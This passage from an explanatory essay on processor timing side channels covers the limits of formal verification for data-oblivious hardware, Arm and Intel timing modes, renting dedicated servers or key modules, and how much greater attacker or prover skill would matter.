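Ibex and Sodor-2 are far simpler than the processors in laptops and servers. Reineke concludes that current verification methods do not scale to complex commercial designs, and thinks this probably applies even to manufacturers, who have the full design. *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* proved that basic arithmetic and multiplication on BOOM take the same time whatever the data, after design-specific adjustments had cut the model to about 47,000 bits. Integer division, floating-point division, square roots and branches failed the test. The proof did not examine memory accesses.

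Arm's and Intel's timing modes, DIT and DOIT, offer a partial contract for commercial chips. Reineke points out that they do not exclude timing differences caused by speculative execution, so nobody has yet managed to express them as a full contract. They are still useful on Apple's M3, for example, where *FLOP* reports that setting the DIT bit turns off the value predictor. Any program can set the bit for itself, so Apple can keep the predictor for ordinary work while cryptographic code runs without it.

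A manufacturer could write a true but useless contract by listing every input of every instruction as something that may leak. No program could handle secrets safely on such a chip. A processor with all seven of the optimisations in *Opening Pandora's Box* would be close to this, unless software could turn them off. Both sides of the argument accept that shortcuts that depend on the data being processed will leak it. They disagree about whether manufacturers will give up those shortcuts, at least while a program is handling secrets, and prove that they have.

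Padding every operation to its worst case would avoid this choice but lose most of the speed, which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider unattractive. They also think leaking even one bit per run is too much for critical programs, because an attacker can often repeat the run with different inputs until they recover the whole secret.

### Giving each customer a separate machine

A customer can also avoid the problem by renting a whole server, which cloud providers already offer. No stranger's program then runs on the same machine, so none can probe the caches, train the branch predictor, sample the buffers or hammer the memory. This also prevents such programs from exploiting components that nobody has identified as leaky.

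The extra cost of renting a whole server depends on how much of it the customer needs. A company whose work fills a 64-core machine pays little more, but one that needs two cores pays for all 64, or 32 times as much, which is why clouds share machines. Reserving whole cores is cheaper, but the customer still shares the last-level cache and memory with others.

Some attacks still work when the victim has a separate machine. A client on the network can time the machine's replies, as in Hertzbleed and KyberSlash, and a cloud provider still controls the hypervisor and the building. A laptop usually has only one user, but its browser runs code from every site that person visits, and using a separate computer for each website is impractical.

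A compromise is to move only the keys to a separate device, such as the small modules that Knox can verify. The server's processor may still leak other data, but the keys never pass through it. This suits a certificate authority or a bank. It does less for a hospital or an AI service, because the records and conversations that the keys protect must be decrypted on the server before use. An attacker who takes over the server can also make the module sign things without learning the key.

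### What superhuman skill would change

If manufacturers keep adding shortcuts that depend on data, there will always be another leak, and skill mainly determines how soon someone finds it. A much more capable attacker might need only weeks to find a leak like the one in AMD's divider, which went unreported for about nine years. An equally capable manufacturer could find it first, but would still have to decide whether to give up the speed gained from the shortcut. Customers with valuable secrets would have to assume that any processor they share with strangers leaks.

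If manufacturers instead prove that their chips satisfy a useful contract, an attacker's skill matters much less. A correct proof limits the information in the attacker's observations for every program the attacker could write, and by the data-processing inequality, no analysis can extract more than the observations contain. The attacker would have to look for mistakes in the contract, software that ignores it, or physical effects that the proof leaves out, most obviously those involving power, voltage and disturbed memory cells. An attacker who only runs software can reach these effects only through what the machine offers to programs, such as energy readings, clock speed or rapid memory access.

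Greater skill would also make proofs easier to produce. Much of the difficulty is in finding invariants, statements about a design that stay true in every cycle and imply the result. For complex processors, engineers still have to work out many of these by hand, and Tan and colleagues note that the work for one design rarely carries over to the next. A system that could find invariants for a commercial processor would remove the main technical obstacle that Reineke describes. The manufacturer would still have to run it on the final design, because outsiders do not have the circuit.
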